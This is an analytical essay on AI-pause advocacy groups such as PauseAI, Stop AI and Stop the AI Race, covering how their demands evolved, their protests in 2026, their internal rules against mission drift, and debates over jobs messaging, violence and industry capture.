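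In its July 2025 press release, Stop AI demanded only a permanent ban on AGI. The group may not have dropped its other demands, since a press release for one protest doesn't have to list them all. It doesn't seem to have published a newer statement of its demands. In April 2026, Valerie Sizemore, one of its leaders, told Goldman that the group was still concentrating on protests at the San Francisco headquarters of frontier AI companies.

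### The march of 14 November 2026

On 14 November 2026, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Stop the AI Race, Michaël Trazzi's group, which is separate from Stop AI, organised the demonstration. It was the group's fourth since March, and the group held others in about twenty cities the same day, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. Clémence Peyrot, the executive director of Pause IA, said around a hundred people attended in Paris.

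The marchers wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who planned to meet in Shenzhen the following Thursday, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»* reported that Trazzi told the crowd he feared American and Chinese companies would soon build AI intelligent enough to kill all of them. People chanted that they didn't want an AI race or a robot war. Neither report mentions demands about data centres, automation, schools or the climate. Protesters did raise such subjects at the October walkout, but Irreplaceable organised it.

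Stop the AI Race has changed its demand over the year. In July, it wanted chief executives to promise a pause if all their major competitors did the same. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reported that the group also wanted a temporary international halt to training more powerful models. Existing systems would stay in use, and researchers would move to narrower AI and safety. In September, organisers planned to march to San Francisco's City Hall to talk to local lawmakers, and cited AI hacking incidents as a reason for concern (KTVU's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026)).

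The idea of an international agreement predated November, but the direct appeal to the two presidents was new. The group also now wanted to ban superintelligence instead of temporarily stopping the training of stronger models. As with the Pro-Human AI Declaration, such a ban could let companies keep training stronger models unless the treaty included an earlier limit.

One marcher, the former software engineer Zack M. Davis, pointed out that if only Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI would pull ahead, and if only the United States did, China would. His AI-generated poster showed ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as humanoid athletes giving up a race. Stop AI's proposal would have banned the poster, and the illustrators who marched in London might have objected to it. But he fully supported his own march's demand, because a treaty on superintelligence has nothing to do with image generators.

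**How the groups' formal demands changed**

| Group and date | What should stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI, May 2023 | AI development | "Until we are sufficiently prepared" |
| PauseAI, October 2024 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Until developers can make them safe and democratic institutions can control them |
| PauseAI, mid-2026 | Development of advanced general-purpose AI | Until people know how to keep superintelligent systems safe and under control |
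| Stop AI, late 2024 or early 2025 | General-purpose AI, AI-generated media and several other present uses of AI | Permanently |
| Stop AI, July 2025 | Development of AGI | Permanently |
| Stop the AI Race, July 2026 | Frontier development, if every major company stops | Temporarily |
| Stop the AI Race, November 2026 | Development of superintelligence | Press reports give no end date |

### PauseAI's rules against drift

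Da Rui and Fournes list capture and drift among the ways their movement could fail, and describe several safeguards. Capture or drift could happen, for example, if a PauseAI chapter filled up with illustrators who wanted to campaign for a ban on image generators.

PauseAI's only public demand is a pause on advanced AI, so a ban on existing generators would be a second demand. The federation charter binds every chapter to the same core values, mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. Chapters may add to these documents but not contradict them. The illustrators could argue that their ban was an addition, but the central team would probably disagree, since PauseAI's proposal does not restrict existing models.

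A local group that received a regional press enquiry about the new campaign would have to pass it to the national chapter, which would pass important enquiries to PauseAI's communications director. The central team also supplies approved training material and messaging guidelines, so new members should hear the same explanation of the cause wherever they join.

If the illustrators carried on anyway, the central team could revoke their licence to use PauseAI's name. The team was also setting up a way to take back chapters' web domains and social-media accounts, but had not finished by mid-2026. Da Rui and Fournes don't mention ever revoking a licence, so it is hard to know how this would work in a real dispute.

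PauseAI also refuses to associate itself with general anti-AI sentiment. It watches for press coverage that calls its members Luddites and for supporters who describe themselves as against technology. Da Rui and Fournes think the group could recover from such a reputation, but only slowly.

These rules protect the formal demand quite well, because the central team is responsible for public positions, while senior volunteers and chapter leaders advise it through a council. If fifty illustrators joined, they couldn't vote in a new demand. But the rules can't make people care about extinction, and members who find they have little influence may leave.

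The rules also don't bind groups outside the federation, such as PauseAI US, so the threat to revoke a licence presumably doesn't apply to it. One commenter on da Rui and Fournes's post argued that as long as the two organisations share a name, the public will credit or blame each for what the other does, however many disclaimers they publish. PauseAI also can't control how newspapers describe the movement. Hindustan Times called Stop the AI Race "an anti A.I. movement", although the group would let people keep using existing AI.

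### Does the jobs campaign fit the rules?

The jobs campaign follows most of PauseAI's rules. It calls for a pause, is one of the federation's own coordinated campaigns, and says plainly that it isn't trying to save any particular job.

It is harder to reconcile with the refusal to associate with anti-AI sentiment. Chapters have been collecting people's complaints about AI and looking for allies among unions and creative workers, many of whom are angry about the technology. Da Rui and Fournes don't say where a legitimate grievance ends and general anti-AI sentiment begins. They may mean that PauseAI can work with someone who has lost a job to AI but not with someone who wants to get rid of AI altogether, though some people will fit both descriptions.

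PauseAI has two aims that are hard to combine. Da Rui and Fournes say the movement must be "a broad church" to reach critical mass within two to three years, but they also want it to concentrate on catastrophic risk. The jobs campaign does much more to broaden the movement than to focus it on catastrophic risk. It would also have broken the rule, proposed by the organiser who gave up on artists, that extinction should be at the front of everything PauseAI does.

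### Is PauseAI hiding its real reason?

Someone who joins PauseAI to protect her profession might feel tricked if she later read that da Rui and Fournes called employment an "accessible entry point" to a conversation about extinction. They wrote this in an appeal to AI-safety funders, which few such members are likely to see.

PauseAI can reply that its jobs page does mention extinction and that its leaders sincerely believe AI threatens jobs. This is a good answer to the charge of lying, but a weaker one when a visitor reads only the headline, sends a ready-made email and closes the page.

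A commenter who took part in the London march of February 2026 thought PauseAI was saying too little about existential risk. The commenter supports the group and likes joint protests, but complained that one PauseAI representative's speech didn't mention the risk at all. The commenter said that campaigns to contact British MPs had also omitted it, although PauseAI's core documents do mention an "existential or civilisation-scale threat".

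Transformer reported that PauseAI's leaders did talk about existential risk at the march, so the commenter was probably describing one speech among several. Still, other speakers at a joint protest can talk about corporate power or stolen art, and they are unlikely to bring up extinction if PauseAI's speaker doesn't. A volunteer director of PauseAI Australia asked a colleague to raise the complaint at the federation's international meetings.

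Politicians could be misled as well. Da Rui and Fournes argue that the number of emails from constituents matters most, because it shows a politician that voters care and will remember the issue at the next election. They describe these voters as caring about catastrophic risks. If many of the emails come from people worried about their jobs, a politician could reasonably offer a retraining scheme and expect them to welcome it. She might then discount anything PauseAI told her about public concern over extinction. The group could largely avoid this by asking its supporters what worries them and telling politicians what they say.

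If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *March to Stop Superintelligence* leaves no doubt about its aim. The organisers of the Washington march call for a treaty to ban superintelligence because they believe that if anyone builds it with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die, and they say they aren't exaggerating for effect. Nobody could join the march and misunderstand its aim, but someone who would welcome the treaty and thinks extinction is absurd would probably stay at home.

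### After the attack on Sam Altman

In April 2026, an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, drew attention to how PauseAI and Stop AI control their membership and messages. The suspect had posted on each group's public forums. Both groups condemned the violence and said he had never been a member.

Holly Elmore told Goldman that her group, PauseAI US, vets volunteers and tightly controls its message so that people won't associate it with extreme views. She said the suspect had used the international organisation's public server, which is separate from the channels PauseAI US uses for organising. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

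The groups described these as existing precautions, and Goldman doesn't report any new ones. PauseAI had already begun to professionalise in December 2025, so the attack can't have been the original reason for its stricter organisation, though it probably made the rules on violence feel more urgent. In their post two months later, da Rui and Fournes wrote that PauseAI would publicly disown anyone who advocated violence, and that failing to act quickly could be catastrophic for the movement. Even if vetting keeps a dangerous person out of an organising role, that person can still read a public forum.

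The attack also made it harder to argue that the groups should lead with extinction. Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. PauseAI's supporters may accuse it of hiding its main concern if it leads with jobs, but critics may hold it responsible for what frightened people do if it leads with extinction. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, distinguished campaigning for a pause from trying to destroy technology by force, and thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups.

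### What do the members want?

The best evidence about members' motives is still an Australian organiser's estimate that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other problems. The organiser, a maths teacher who helped found the chapter, was giving an impression of a small group, not survey results. Some of that half may also fear extinction.

The most committed volunteers may worry more about extinction than other members do. A reply on PauseAI's behalf described its engaged volunteers as people deeply convinced that humanity is on the edge of a precipice. One volunteer wrote that a talk by the AI-safety campaigner Connor Leahy had moved him to join. He then went to PauseAI's training event in Brussels, and in March 2026 he quit his job as a software developer to volunteer full time. People who comment on an AI-safety forum are more likely than most to fear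 extinction, so they can't represent the whole membership. But their accounts fit the Australian estimate if many people with other concerns join but then do less.

The balance matters because PauseAI plans to grow by having organisers train the next organisers. Suppose each organiser passed on the focus on extinction to nine in ten trainees, and those who missed it couldn't pass it on. After five rounds of training, only 59 percent of the newest organisers would share the focus. The real rate is unknown, and central training should offset some of the loss, but a barely noticeable change in each round could become large if PauseAI grows as quickly as it hopes.

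Da Rui and Fournes suggest that people with other worries come round to the group's demand for a pause. They say that at the assembly after the London march, attendees concerned about present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". The commenter who had marched was also at the assembly and flatly disagreed. In the commenter's account, people sat at tables of about eight and shared their worries, then one person from each table summed them up. Several of these summaries mentioned extinction because some people had believed in that risk before they arrived. The organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began.

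The commenter's version is more convincing because it describes how the event worked and comes from a supporter who was considering a donation, whereas da Rui and Fournes were asking for money. The commenter couldn't hear every table, so may have missed a few people changing their minds. But the assembly produced a list of concerns, which is little reason to think everyone there came to support a pause.

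People can support the same demand for different reasons. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, wrote that he joined the July march because its demand was simple and companies could conceivably meet it. He would not have joined a march about the "diffuse concept of 'AI BAD'". He also thought a pause would be worthwhile even if the danger turned out to be less than existential, because it would show that people can still make choices about powerful technology. The groups might attract more people like him with a narrow demand than with a longer list of complaints.

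### Could industry take over the movement?

Some critics think a broad movement would end up helping the companies it opposes. A commenter relayed this argument from a private group chat whose members were mostly hostile to stopping AGI research. They argued that campaigners who create a large "blob" of political will can't control how others use it, and that industry could turn public anger into rules that strengthen the biggest AI companies or leave China alone in the lead. They cited the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railways and which, they said, the railway industry took over.

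In a modern version, Congress might answer a wave of protests with an expensive licensing system that only the three largest AI companies could afford. Politicians would say they had listened, and the companies would have fewer competitors and official approval.

One reader replied that this would be no worse than having no rules, since fewer companies would be racing. The reader added that the railway example counts against every attempt at regulation, whether or not a popular movement is behind it. The commenter answered that the size of the risk could differ, because a few people negotiating privately can keep to their purpose more easily than a crowd can. The commenter still supported a public campaign to stop AGI research.

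PauseAI replied that it isn't building a "blob", by which it meant people whom organisers occasionally activate to take a small action, or a movement like Occupy Wall Street that shares a complaint but has no clear demand. PauseAI wants its members to have lasting responsibilities and its demand to be so clear that everyone would notice if someone tampered with it. The distinction is useful, but some of PauseAI's own work doesn't meet this standard, because someone who uses its email tool once and never comes back is part of a blob.

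The vaguer wording of 2026 also makes tampering harder to detect. If PauseAI asks for a limit of 10²⁵ FLOPs and Congress passes 10²⁷, everyone can see the difference. If it asks for a pause on dangerous systems, officials and companies can argue for years about which systems are dangerous. PauseAI therefore needs both a lasting slogan and a current technical proposal that its supporters know about. Without the proposal, a member who joined because she was worried about her job could not tell a real pause from a fake one.

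PauseAI also relies on members who have seen this happen in other movements. When an Australian volunteer suggested guidelines for ethical investors that would consider companies' contributions to catastrophic risk, a colleague from another chapter quickly warned of a sham industry consortium. The colleague had worked on climate campaigns and gave examples of greenwashing. This is only one story from a PauseAI director, but it shows how recruits from other causes can help protect the movement's aim.

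Another commenter proposed making it clear to outsiders who has the authority to state the movement's demands. A company would then find it harder to satisfy a friendly splinter group and claim to have satisfied everyone. In Germany, PauseAI already has one main lobbyist for politicians to contact. Doing this across the whole movement would be harder, since PauseAI, PauseAI US, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race all have their own leaders and want somewhat different things.

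### Who would lead the anger instead?

PauseAI's supporters also argue that a movement against AI will form whatever they do. One commenter, who works in French AI safety, thought that if PauseAI didn't lead it, another group would, perhaps over labour or copyright. Da Rui and Fournes warn that public concern could find "more diffuse or more hostile outlets" and make it embarrassing to care about AI safety. If they are right, a group that talks only about extinction would keep its aims clear but lose any influence over a much larger movement.

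The October walkout partly supports them, because Irreplaceable, a much newer group, led it. But PauseAI had begun its jobs campaign months earlier, and its broader message hadn't made it the leader of the people who were angry. PauseAI has no organised presence in most American cities, where PauseAI US is better known, and a slogan about jobs couldn't make up for that.

The argument is stronger when it is about giving people something useful to do. Lubrano told Goldman that the Luddites opposed the way machinery disrupted their lives, and that some turned to violence after nobody listened. Ignoring similar concerns about AI could cause resentment now. Sizemore said the attack on Altman made Stop AI's nonviolent organising more important, because the organising gives people "something other than violence to do". That applies equally to people who fear extinction and people who have lost work.
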